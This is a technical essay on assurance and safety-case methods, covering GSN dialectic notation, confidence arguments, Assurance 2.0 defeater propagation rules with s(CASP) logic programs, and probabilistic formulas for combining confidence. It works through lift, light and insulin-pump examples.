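In a security example from the SCSC guidance, the claim that the analysts have identified all threats is supported by a structured brainstorm. A critic objects that brainstorming is a poor method. The author replies that standards recommend it, and crosses out the objection. Then somebody finds a threat that isn't in the register. The author replies that this threat is unrealistic where the system operates, and crosses that out too. The second reply holds only while the system stays there. If the owner moves the system, the threat may become real, and somebody will have to remember to remove the cross.

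Suppose the report of the jammed switch is correct and the author crosses out the goal about the switches. The author must then decide whether to cross out the claim about the car, which has lost its support but might still be true. The top claim raises the same question, and perhaps it should stand if the doors also have a mechanical lock. SCSC's account of the new notation defines the crosses but gives no rule for these decisions. In the GSN tool that *Dialectic Extension* documents, the author marks each defeated element and link by hand. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that people may judge an argument robust enough to survive a challenge, and asks them to write down their reasons and have others review them. Assurance 2.0, by contrast, has rules for how doubt spreads.

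### Two arguments to keep in step

Hawkins and colleagues report, from what they call preliminary experience, that separation made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. They give no measurements, but the reduction in size is easy to believe because separation moves material out of the core argument. Besides tidying the argument, the rule about system claims makes an author decide whether a sentence is about the lift or about the paperwork.

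The drawback of separating the two arguments is that a reader of the safety argument sees less of what it depends on. A black square looks the same whether the deficits behind it are trivial or serious. A link without a square is also ambiguous. SCSC recommends claim points only where an assertion is critical, unusual or hard to be confident about, so the link may be uncontroversial, or the author may have forgotten to add one. SCSC also removes from its example diagram the assumption that the analysts have identified all hazards completely and correctly, because a confidence argument now covers it. The assumption is better supported, but someone who reads only the safety argument no longer sees it.

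The two arguments can also stop matching. If a maintenance company fits cheaper door switches, the goal about switches still reads correctly, but the confidence argument is still based on inspections of the old ones. Somebody has to follow the label to the confidence argument to notice the mismatch. Even when the confidence argument is up to date, no rule determines how a deficit affects the top claim. One author may accept a deficit at one claim point and another author may accept a deficit at the next, without either checking whether the two are acceptable together.

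One response is to join the arguments again. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, object that separate arguments are hard to show to a reader at the same time. They propose an element called a rationale, an expanded form of GSN's justification, which explains why these premises support this claim in this context. The confidence argument for a step is attached to its rationale, so a reader sees the step and the reasons for trusting it together, and software can hide either part. Authors can still keep a complete confidence argument elsewhere and link to it. The position of a black square shows whether a doubt is about inference, context or evidence, and a diagram with rationales loses that information.

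Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tried this on a published safety case for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. The safety part had over 600 elements, including 96 claims, and the review found 127 defeaters. The case was a research draft with some of its evidence missing, and they say they can't tell whether that number is high. The reviewer started with a list of five types of defeater but soon found that searching freely worked better. When they later grouped the results, they were surprised to get roughly the three categories of the York claim points, which mildly supports the York classification, though only from a single case.

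They then dealt with a subset of the defeaters. Some needed a confidence argument, some needed changes to the main argument, and some needed both. So a doubt that starts in the confidence argument may turn out to be about the system, as the one about the worn brake did.

### Challenging a case while building it

Hawkins's 2025 method keeps the safety and confidence arguments separate and has developers raise doubts earlier. His main example of bad practice is the safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss. Hawkins thinks that new notations and tools won't fix such bad practice. He wants developers to stop assuming that the system is safe and only writing the case afterwards.

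In his method, the developers write one level of the safety argument and then stop. Before going down a level, they list the significant challenges to what they have just written, choose an answer to each, and carry it out. They can:

- rebut the challenge
- change the system or the argument
- write a confidence argument
- write an operational argument, about how people use and maintain the system
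- set up monitoring for counter-evidence that may appear later

For operational arguments, he uses operational claim points. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) introduced these so that operators can find the parts of a case that concern them. Outside reviewers then look for challenges the developers missed, and the system's owners keep watching for new challenges after it enters service.

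Hawkins returns to the insulin pump to show how this works. For the worry that the design document may not match the manufactured pump, he uses a confidence argument about the engineers' qualifications, reviews and document control. For the worry that patients may ignore the user's guide, he uses an operational argument based on training and audits, and some of that evidence won't exist until people are using the pump. For the worry that the hazard log is incomplete, he uses both a confidence argument about how the analysts compiled the log and a scheme for reporting new hazards. Experience with earlier pumps shows that patients can be allergic to the materials. This hazard isn't in the log, so the developers add it, along with a goal to deal with it.

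In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues accepted tampering as a remaining deficit, because patients are responsible and the pump checks itself. In 2025, the developers instead rebut the tampering challenge with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof, and remove the challenge from the main diagram while keeping a record of it. This is a stronger answer if the tests are good, but they can only cover the kinds of tampering that the testers thought of.

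The example covers only the first level of a simple argument, and Hawkins says the method still needs trials on more complex cases and by independent developers. The allergy is also a convenient test because it was already known from earlier pumps. Developers of a new kind of device have no such history and must think of the missing hazard themselves.

In the lift example, engineers using the method would have to stop after writing the goal about the controller and before accepting the proof as its evidence. If someone then asked how long the motor takes to respond, the engineers could still add the delay to the model and prove a theorem about it.

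## A newly installed light: how a doubt spreads through an argument

An author who crosses out a goal in GSN has to judge what happens to the claims above it, whereas Assurance 2.0 has fixed rules for this. Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and the British consultancy Adelard, developed Assurance 2.0 with Rushby. It requires logically sound arguments whose defeaters have all been refuted or accepted as residual risks. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains the rules with a simple system. An electrician has installed a new light, and somebody wants assurance that it works.

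### Conditions beside each step

An Assurance 2.0 argument is a tree of claims. Each reasoning step leads from one or more subclaims to a parent claim, and most steps also have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step holds. For the light, the parent is the top claim, "the light is OK". The subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and the sideclaim is that there is nothing else to consider. In logical form:

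$$\text{nothing else matters} \wedge \text{bulb OK} \wedge \text{switch OK} \wedge \text{wiring OK} \Rightarrow \text{light OK}$$

Three sound parts only suggest that the light works, but adding the sideclaim makes the conclusion follow deductively. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want every step to be deductive. They argue that if the subclaims merely "strongly suggest" the parent claim, the step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

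Logically, a sideclaim is a subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish the two because the conditions on a step are often the main source of remaining doubt. They say a sideclaim might record, for example, the fidelity of a model or the qualification of a tool.

A proof needs exactly these conditions. In Assurance 2.0 the argument omits the proof and contains only a claim such as "the source code satisfies the specification", with the verification as its evidence. So far this is close to the single GSN circle under H1. But the step from that claim to a claim about the real lift has a place to state "the model is faithful" and "the specification is adequate", and a reviewer can attach a doubt to either.

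### Doubts that question and doubts that contradict

A developer or reviewer records a concern by drawing a defeater that points to any node in the argument. At first, its text may be only "I think there's something missing here". Later, somebody builds a subcase beneath it, a smaller argument that supports or refutes the defeater.

Most defeaters are exploratory: they call their target into question without necessarily contradicting it. People have to judge whether the concern bears on the target, and the rules then assume that judgement is correct. By the time the case is finished, the developers should have refuted each exploratory defeater or accepted it as a residual risk, though they can keep the refuted ones as comments for later readers.

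An exact defeater negates the claim it points to, as "the light is faulty" negates "the light is OK". It is a step within the argument, so it can stay in a finished case. An author who refutes "the light is faulty" has established that the light is OK. Assurance 2.0 accommodates the eliminative argumentation of Goodenough and colleagues in this way. The software can't tell whether one English sentence negates another, so the author has to declare that a defeater is exact.

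### True, false and unsupported

Every claim has one of three values. It is true if the argument establishes it, false if the argument refutes it, and otherwise unsupported, because nobody has argued for it yet or somebody has challenged its support. The values move up from the bottom of the tree according to these rules.

| Part of the argument | Value |
|---|---|
| An assumption | True |
| A claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
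| A claim about what the evidence is ("the tests ran without failure") | True if the evidence is there, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim about what the evidence means ("the switch works") | True, unsupported or false, depending on whether the evidence strongly favours it, says little, or strongly contradicts it |
| The parent of an ordinary ("and") step | True if all subclaims and the sideclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
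| The parent of an "or" step | True if the sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| The target of an exploratory defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| The target of an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |
| A defeater that the developers accept as a residual risk | False |

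An exploratory defeater overrides all other support for its target, so even a doubt with no argument beneath it makes the target unsupported. A true defeater also makes the target unsupported rather than false, because it may not contradict the target. A worn brake is a good reason to distrust the inference about the lift car, but it doesn't show that the car has ever moved with a door open. To decide what to do next, the developers have to look at the defeater's value. If it is unsupported, they need to investigate it further, and if it is true, they need to change the argument and perhaps the lift.

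The value "false" doesn't pass up through an ordinary step either. The lift argument is that if the switches are reliable, the delay is negligible and the car can't move without the motor, then H1 is gone. If an inspector finds that the switches are unreliable, the parent becomes unsupported, because the argument no longer gives a reason to think H1 is gone. Concluding that H1 is present would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of going from "if A then B" to "if not A then not B". H1 could still be gone because the lift may have mechanical locks that aren't in the argument.

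The light is an exception because a dead bulb means the light isn't OK, so "false" could safely pass to the top. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that this is legitimate whenever the subclaims together are equivalent to the parent. But their software doesn't interpret the wording of claims, so it can't recognise these cases, and an author who wants the value "false" has to use an exact defeater.

An author using GSN's crosses can't mark a claim as "unsupported", meaning that it has lost its support but may still be true. In Assurance 2.0, a confirmed report of a jammed switch makes both the claim about the car and the top claim unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues think their approach best balances usefulness and rigour. They report no trial comparing the two methods, but under their rules two authors with the same argument get the same answer.

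Logicians already had several systems for reasoning with exceptions, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, set these aside because they answer a different question. A defeasible logic determines what to conclude when a general premise such as "birds fly" has an exception such as penguins. A finished assurance case shouldn't contain unresolved contradictions, so Bloomfield and Rushby wanted to know how much of an argument a doubt affects and how much a good reply restores. The difference is clearest when nobody has answered a doubt. Assurance 2.0 only suspends the doubt's target, whereas in the argumentation theory of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, an argument that nothing attacks is accepted and whatever it attacks is rejected.

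### "Working now is not enough"

Suppose the electrician has good evidence that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and that these are the only things to consider. All the subclaims and the sideclaim are true, so the top claim is true.

A reviewer then objects that the light should also keep working for some time. This objection doesn't contradict any of the three subclaims, so the reviewer points an exploratory defeater at the sideclaim, with the claim that the three cases are insufficient. Normally the developers would see the point at once, make the defeater true by putting under it the assumption that working now is not enough, and then revise the case. Bloomfield and colleagues develop the defeater in more detail to show how the rules work.

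Its subcase lists three possibilities: the bulb, the switch or the wiring is OK now but may soon fail. The reviewer needs only one of these to justify the doubt, so they form an "or" step. The developers leave the branches about the switch and the wiring undeveloped. In the bulb's branch they add an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", and give two ways to support it. The bulb may be an LED, or it may have a label that promises 10,000 hours. In this installation it is an LED. The values now move up the tree:

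1. The evidence shows that the bulb is an LED, so "the bulb has a long life" is true.
2. That claim is the exact defeater of "the bulb is OK now but wears out", which is therefore false.
3. Nobody has argued for or against early failure of the switch or the wiring, so both of those claims are unsupported.
4. None of the three possibilities is true, so the reviewer's defeater is unsupported.
5. Since the defeater isn't false, the sideclaim becomes unsupported.
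6. The main step needs its sideclaim, so the top claim becomes unsupported too.

The developers respond by changing the positive argument. They define "OK" to mean that the light works now and can be expected to keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. They then argue for these two claims separately and keep the old defeater as a comment.

The original claims about the bulb, switch and wiring stay true throughout, because doubt spreads only upwards. Bloomfield and colleagues considered letting it spread downwards too, since a challenge near the top may mean that everything below establishes the wrong thing. That is roughly what happened here, where "OK" had been taken to mean "OK now" in every branch. They decided against downward spread because no calculation can determine which parts of an argument need to change.

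If the developers had instead finished the other two branches and shown that neither the switch nor the wiring will fail soon, all three possibilities would be false. Under the published rules, this still wouldn't refute the defeater or restore the top claim. The parent of an "or" step is true if one of its subclaims is true and unsupported otherwise, so it never becomes false this way. Concluding that the defeater is false would again be denying the antecedent, because ruling out three causes of failure doesn't rule out a fourth, such as water leaking into the fitting. To refute the defeater, the developers need an exact defeater against it, "the three cases are sufficient", supported by an "and" step whose sideclaim is that nothing else will fail.

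The same problem affects a smaller example that Bloomfield and colleagues use to illustrate eliminative argumentation. They attach the exact defeater "the light is faulty" to the top claim, list the reasons it might be true, joined by "or", and refute each one. Taken literally, their rules would leave the top claim unsupported even if every refutation succeeded. The last step needs a separate claim that the list of doubts is complete, an issue that also troubled Goodenough and colleagues.

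### The same rules as a logic program

Bloomfield and colleagues also translate these arguments into logic programs, which are lists of facts and rules that a computer can use to answer queries. For example, the rule `a :- b, c.` means that `a` holds if `b` and `c` both hold. Bloomfield and colleagues use s(CASP), a system that works backwards from a query and returns only the information relevant to it. Murugesan and colleagues (2024) chose s(CASP) for this reason in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*. Working backwards suits the question of whether a top claim follows from its evidence and assumptions, as does leaving out irrelevant information.

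The following program, which is not from either paper, applies the translation to the lift proof. In it, `safe` stands for the claim that the car never leaves a floor with a landing door open.

```
safe :- holds_in_model, model_faithful, spec_adequate.
holds_in_model :- proof_present.
proof_present.
model_faithful.
spec_adequate.
```

The first line is the step from the theorem to the real lift, and its last two conditions would be the sideclaim. The second line connects the theorem to its evidence, the third records that the evidence exists, and the last two lines are assumptions. If someone queries `safe`, s(CASP) proves each condition.

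The s(CASP) system has two kinds of negation. Proving `-safe` means proving that `safe` is false, whereas `not safe` holds whenever it cannot prove `safe`. If s(CASP) can prove neither `safe` nor `-safe`, the claim is unsupported.

Now a reviewer asks about the delay between reading the switches and starting the motor. The translation turns the assumption on the fourth line into a rule:

```
model_faithful :- -delay_matters.
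```

In words, the model is faithful if somebody has shown that the delay doesn't matter. The program contains nothing else about the delay, so s(CASP) can't prove `-delay_matters`, and therefore can't prove `model_faithful` or `safe`. It can't prove `-safe` either, because no rule has that as its conclusion. The top claim is now unsupported, but `holds_in_model` is still true, as it should be, because nobody has found anything wrong with the proof.

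Suppose the engineers reply that the car moves only about a millimetre during the delay. They can add an exact defeater against the doubt:

```
-delay_matters :- movement_negligible.
movement_negligible.
```

With these lines, s(CASP) proves `safe` again. If the engineers had found a dangerous delay and added `delay_matters.` instead, `safe` would have stayed unsupported.

The type of negation determines who has the burden of proof. If the rule were `model_faithful :- not delay_matters.`, the top claim would stay true until somebody proved that the delay mattered, and a reviewer's unanswered question would have no effect. With strict negation, the developers have to prove that the delay doesn't matter before the claim can hold.

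In the version above, `model_faithful` covers both the switches and the delay. The developers could split it by writing `model_faithful :- switches_reliable, delay_negligible.` and then attach doubts to each premise by name. If a second proof relies on the same switches, its rule can use the same name, and a doubt about the switches will affect both proofs. But s(CASP) doesn't interpret the names, so if another engineer writes `contacts_sound` for the same premise, the program will treat it as unrelated.

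It is unclear how much of this the method's own software, Clarissa/ASCE, can do. In their 2024 report on defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues say that the tool "does not currently support refutational reasoning", meaning it doesn't yet work out when claims are false. But in an edition of their confidence report dated the same month, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a plugin that evaluates arguments with defeaters by the same method. Their project page, *Assurance 2.0*, cites work from April 2026 and lists support for defeaters and for s(CASP), but doesn't resolve this discrepancy. The 2022 datasheet for Adelard's *ASCE* covers only the handling of defeaters, such as hiding them, listing them and marking them as addressed.

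A developer can skip refutational reasoning by marking a defeater as addressed, and the software then treats it as a comment. Because a full refutation can be tedious, Bloomfield and Rushby let developers leave it incomplete and mark the defeater by hand, once they are satisfied that it is defeated and have explained why. The top claim's value then depends on the developer's decision, so a reviewer needs to read the explanation.

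### How far a doubt reaches and how much it matters

An ordinary step needs all its subclaims, so in an argument made of such steps, a single unresolved doubt anywhere leaves the top claim unsupported. This strict test of whether a case is finished follows from the aim of Assurance 2.0, which is an argument so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision.

The rules are much less helpful for deciding what to work on. Suppose the lift case has two open doubts, one that the proof file has the wrong date and one that the brake is worn. Either is enough to make the top claim unsupported, so answering only one changes nothing at the top. The same would be true of answering nine doubts out of ten. The rules show which claims a doubt affects on the way up. A doubt deep in the tree affects more claims than one near the top, but that doesn't make it more important.

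Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, encounter this problem with systems already in service. People discover new threats after deployment, so a team may have several defeaters to investigate at once and should begin with the most significant. The team can't identify those from the value of the top claim, so the paper proposes a separate way to prioritize defeaters.

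Importance does matter in Assurance 2.0 when developers accept a residual risk, since they have to argue that its likelihood and consequences are tolerable. But the accepted defeater then gets the value "false", the same as a refuted one. The top claim is true either way, so a reader has to check the list of residual risks to see what the developers accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby also calculate numerical confidence, but only for arguments that have already passed the logical test.

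### Two arguments joined by "and"

Suppose the developers of the lift have two separate arguments that H1 is gone. One uses the proof about the controller, and the other relies on a mechanical lock that holds the car while any landing door is open. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, they would join these with "and":

```
safe :- safe_by_proof, safe_by_lock.
```

If somebody doubts that the model is faithful, `safe_by_proof` becomes unsupported, and so does `safe`, even though the doubt does not affect the argument about the lock.

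Bloomfield and colleagues do this on purpose. Developers offer a second argument so that assessors who dislike the first have another to consider. If the two were joined by "or", the developers could establish the claim with the first argument and leave the second empty, and those assessors would have no alternative.

They make a similar argument about a system with two redundant subsystems, A and B, where either one is enough for safety. If "or" joined the subclaims, developers could argue only about the situation in which A works, even though nobody knows in advance which subsystem will work. For the argument to be valid, developers have to show that the system is safe when only A works, when only B works, and when both work, since two working subsystems might interfere with each other. "And" is clearly right because the three subclaims cover different situations, any of which the system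 could encounter.

For two complete arguments about the same situation, the "and" is a way to make developers finish both, and it hides what the top claim actually depends on. If the lock is sufficient on its own, the model's fidelity isn't a load-bearing assumption, but it looks like one. Rushby's 2013 test, which switches off a doubtful premise and runs the prover again, could tell the difference. One can get the same information from s(CASP) by writing two rules:

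```
safe :- safe_by_proof.
safe :- safe_by_lock.
```

In a logic program, two rules with the same conclusion act as an "or", so s(CASP) still proves `safe` from the second rule when the model is in doubt. A reviewer could run the first version to check that the developers have finished every argument they promised, and the second to see whether the top claim would fail without the assumption. The second result is meaningful only if the lock and the controller don't share a weakness.

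### What counts as true until somebody objects

A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, but if its author labels it an assumption, the rules count it as true. The author is supposed to justify the assumption, but the justification plays no part in the calculation. The rules treat evidence in much the same way. They count `proof_present` as true if there is a proof, and people have to judge in the next step up whether it proves anything useful.

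The software also treats every reasoning step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick a box on each step they accept. They preferred defeaters because a defeater can contain the reasons for an objection, and because the same rules can handle both unsound steps and open doubts. The disadvantage is that a step nobody has read looks the same as one a reviewer has checked and accepted, whereas with tick boxes the unread step would have an empty box.

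The program assigns no value to an assumption that nobody has written down. If the lift program had omitted `model_faithful` and its rule had been only `safe :- holds_in_model, spec_adequate.`, s(CASP) would still have proved `safe`, and from fewer premises. A more careful author who writes the condition down therefore has one more premise to defend.

Sideclaims help a little here. In the light example, the sideclaim was that the bulb, switch and wiring were all there was to consider, which gave the reviewer something to object to. But it didn't cover how long the light should last, and a person had to think of that. Bloomfield and colleagues leave methods of searching for defeaters to a separate report. Murugesan and colleagues are exploring whether s(CASP) can find some defeaters automatically by using abducibles, which are statements the program may suppose to be true or false while it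 looks for ways a conclusion could fail. This might show an engineer that `safe` depends on `spec_adequate`, but it wouldn't turn up a worn brake unless somebody had already written a statement about the brake.

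## Putting numbers on doubt when claims share an assumption

The logical rules of Assurance 2.0 can't show whether a worn brake matters more than a misdated proof file, but numerical estimates might. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true, and doubt as one minus confidence. Assessors estimate the probability of each assumption and of each claim that rests directly on evidence. They then use formulas to calculate confidence in the higher claims, one step of the argument at a time.

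The trouble is that the probability of two claims together depends on how the claims are related, and an argument tree doesn't show that.

### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

Until 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby offered two formulas. Suppose a parent claim has $n$ subclaims, with confidence $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and needs all of them. The product rule multiplies:

$$c_{\text{parent}} = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n$$

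This is exact if the subclaims are independent, meaning that learning that some are true doesn't change the probability of the others. The sum of doubts doesn't require independence. Writing $d_i = 1 - c_i$ for the doubt in each subclaim,

$$d_{\text{parent}} \le \min(1,\; d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n)$$

This holds because the step fails only if at least one subclaim is false, and the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. In terms of confidence, the same formula is

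$$c_{\text{parent}} \ge \max(0,\; c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n - (n-1))$$

The right-hand side is the Fréchet lower bound, the lowest confidence possible however the subclaims are related. For three subclaims at 0.9, the product is 0.729 and the bound is 0.7. The two formulas give similar answers when the doubts are few and small.

Both formulas give very low values in deep arguments. In the 2024 edition of their earlier confidence report, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a step with three subclaims and a sideclaim, each at 0.99, which gives the parent 0.96. If each further level combines four results from the level below, the product rule gives 0.85 at the second level, 0.52 at the third and about 0.07 at the fourth, where the sum of doubts gives zero. A developer with 256 items of evidence, each 99% certain, would therefore have far less confidence than a developer with four.

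In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either formula for general use. Both formulas give very low values, and their results depend almost entirely on the figures at the bottom of the argument rather than on how the argument connects them. Logic requires every subclaim to be true, whatever its purpose. But a developer may add a second subclaim to cover a different circumstance, or to cover the same circumstance in another way, and that subclaim ought to raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the two formulas for special cases and to spot weak subclaims.

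### A formula for each kind of step

Their new method starts from "concerns", the scenarios in which the parent claim would be false. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns, and the right formula depends on how the eliminated sets overlap.

Their main example is the claim that a program has no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but that a fault might activate. Testing supports the claim with 95% confidence, and static analysis supports it with 90%. The two methods work differently, so Bloomfield and Rushby call the step diverse and assume that the methods fail independently. They therefore multiply the doubts:

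$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

Confidence in the parent is 99.5%. The product rule would have given about 86%, which is less than either method provides alone.

In a partitioned step, the subclaims cover separate situations, such as one hazard alone, another hazard alone, and everything else. Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in the subclaims, weighting each by its situation's share of the risk. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%. In a contained step, one subclaim eliminates every concern that the others do, so only the highest confidence counts. In a cumulative step, each subclaim depends on the success of the ones before it, as when operators must detect a fault before they can respond to it. Assessors multiply together the probabilities of each subclaim given the earlier ones.

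Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas using three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Relation among the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (sum of doubts) | $1 - (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2)$ | 0.55 |
| Independent, and all necessary (product rule) | $0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8$ | 0.612 |
| Cumulative, with conditional values 0.89 and 0.95 | $0.9 \times 0.89 \times 0.95$ | 0.761 |
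| Partitioned, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | $0.45 + 0.255 + 0.16$ | 0.865 |
| Contained | $\max(0.9, 0.85, 0.8)$ | 0.9 |
| Diverse | $1 - 0.1 \times 0.15 \times 0.2$ | 0.997 |

The same three estimates give results from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on the row, so an assessor can make a larger error by picking the wrong row than by misjudging the evidence.

In the hazard example, the partitioned formula gives 90.5%, which is higher than the 80% for the weakest part. If the parent claim is that the system can handle every situation, its probability can't exceed 80%, because the claim is false whenever that part is false. The 90.5% is an average, and it gives the probability that the system can handle whichever situation arises. That is useful to know, but someone who reads "90.5% confidence that the system is safe" can't tell which of these two claims the number refers to.

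Finally, the assessors multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim. In the unreachable-code example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse enough, which reduces 99.5% to 89.5%. The lower figure is too low if testing alone justifies 95%, because adding static analysis can't weaken the test results. Multiplying in this way discounts all the evidence if the methods aren't diverse enough, although only the second method would become less useful.

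### One assumption under two claims

None of these kinds of step is designed for two subclaims that rest on the same assumption, though such cases are common. In their 2024 edition, Bloomfield and Rushby mention a computer that must keep its tasks separate in both time and memory. These are distinct claims, but one operating system kernel may enforce both, so a fault in it could defeat both.

The following example is the author's own and uses the lift. One controller switches the motor off whenever a landing door is open, and another applies the brake. Both read the same door switches. Suppose we have 0.9 confidence that the switches signal correctly. For each controller, we also have separate evidence that it does its job if the switches work, with confidence 0.95, and we take these three judgements to be independent. If the switches don't signal correctly, neither controller does its job.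 Each subclaim then has confidence

$$0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

Now suppose the lift needs both controllers, because the motor can overpower the brake and the car can roll away without the brake. The product rule and the correct calculation give

$$0.855^2 = 0.731 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 0.95^2 = 0.812$$

In a different lift, either controller might be enough, because the brake can hold the car against the motor and the gears stop it from rolling when the motor is off. Treating the two subclaims as independent and multiplying their doubts gives the figure on the left, and the correct calculation is on the right:

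$$1 - 0.145^2 = 0.979 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times (1 - 0.05^2) = 0.898$$

The product rule counts the doubt about the switches twice when the lift needs both controllers, so it gives too little confidence. If either controller is enough, the independent calculation gives too much confidence, because it assumes that one controller could have good switches while the other has bad ones.

The second error is worse because it understates the doubt. In the lift that needs both controllers, the calculated doubt is 0.269 instead of 0.188, which might lead engineers to do some unnecessary work. In the other lift, it is 0.021 instead of 0.102, about five times too small. Adding a third controller that reads the same switches would raise the confidence calculated by assuming independence to 0.997, while the correct confidence would stay just below 0.9.

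The example also contradicts Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 expectation that any reasonable estimate would lie between the sum of doubts and the product. For the lift that needs both controllers, the sum of doubts gives 0.71 and the product gives 0.731, but the correct value is 0.812.

The arithmetic is easy to correct once somebody has noticed the shared assumption. The assessor calculates as if the switches were certain to work, then multiplies by 0.9 once at the end. In Assurance 2.0, the assessor does this by putting the claim about the switches in the sideclaim of the step that joins the two controllers. The cumulative formula also works when both controllers are necessary. If the claim about the motor is true, the switches must be working, so the claim about the brake has confidence 0.95, and the confidence in both claims together is $0.855 \times 0.95 = 0.812$.

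*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar precaution into a method for GSN. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. A goal with an assumption attached can stay conditional on that assumption as assessors carry its confidence up the diagram. When they want an unconditional figure, they "consume" the assumption at a goal and must not apply it again higher up. In the lift example, this gives the right answer if both goals stay conditional on the switches until the step that joins them, but it counts the assumption twice if each goal consumes it separately.

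Herd and colleagues also say that their main rules for combining opinions assume independent evidence, and that real cases often violate this assumption, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset or AI model. They leave a systematic treatment of dependent evidence to future work.

For complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. They use one for software testing, where developers derive both the program and the test oracle (the source of expected results) from the same specification. In their illustration, the oracle has a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, but only 2% if it isn't. Software can't generate this network from the argument tree alone, because the tree has no arrow from the specification to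 the oracle and someone has to supply that connection.

### Changing the hazard list

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used other theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. The papers proposing these techniques usually supported them with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then changed the inputs to look for an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had an unsuitable example.

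One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, reproduced by Bloomfield and Rushby, concerns a Bayesian technique by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. The example argues that a system is safe because its developers have identified and eliminated hazards A and B, which assumes that the hazard list is complete. Originally, confidence in the list is 85%, and the calculated confidence in safety is 89.460%. Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, and confidence in safety rose only to 89.996%. When they lowered confidence in the list to 0.01%, confidence in safety was still 86.404%. The technique therefore gives nearly the same confidence in safety even when the developers have almost certainly missed a hazard.

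The figures suggest where the fault lies. If $w$ is confidence in the hazard list, the following formula, which neither report gives, reproduces all three results to within 0.01 of a percentage point:

$$0.9 \times (0.96 + 0.04w)$$

Here 0.9 is the confidence that the developers have dealt with A and B. Even with $w = 0$, confidence in the safety claim is still 96% of what it would be with a perfect list. The multiplication was correct, but the table supplied to the network gave the list little effect on the result.

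Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the version with 0.01% would never reach the calculation in Assurance 2.0, because nobody could judge such a doubtful sideclaim to be true and the case would fail the logical test. They also point out that their method multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim, which gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.009% if someone insists on using 0.01%. They consider these values appropriate.

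Multiplication does make the hazard list affect the result, but 0.009% is strange under their own definition of confidence. If confidence is the probability that a claim is true, this figure means that the system is almost certainly unsafe. An incomplete hazard list doesn't show that, since the system may happen to handle the missing hazard. Their logical rules avoid this mistake by treating such a claim as unsupported instead of false. The figure makes more sense as a lower limit on the probability of safety. Subjective logic can distinguish lack of support from disbelief, but Herd and colleagues assign full disbelief to a conclusion whose premise fails in their worked example, which they call a conservative choice.

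The logical test is a good answer to the extreme counterexamples. In one of these, nineteen subclaims have high confidence and a twentieth has very low confidence, which the average hides. Assurance 2.0 would stop at the twentieth. But if the assessors accept all twenty as true, with nineteen at 99% and one at 70%, the equally weighted average is about 98%, even though a parent claim that needs all twenty can't have more than 70% confidence. It is also unclear how strict the logical test is in practice, because Bloomfield and Rushby recalculate an AI safety case in which one subclaim has only 48% confidence.

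Another counterexample uses two subclaims at 95% and 50%, whose average is 72.5%. Replacing the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because partitions usually follow natural divisions and because ten small test campaigns would each justify less confidence than one large one. Their weighted formula is a better defence, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten smaller subclaims share the weight of the original, but assessors then have to justify the weights.

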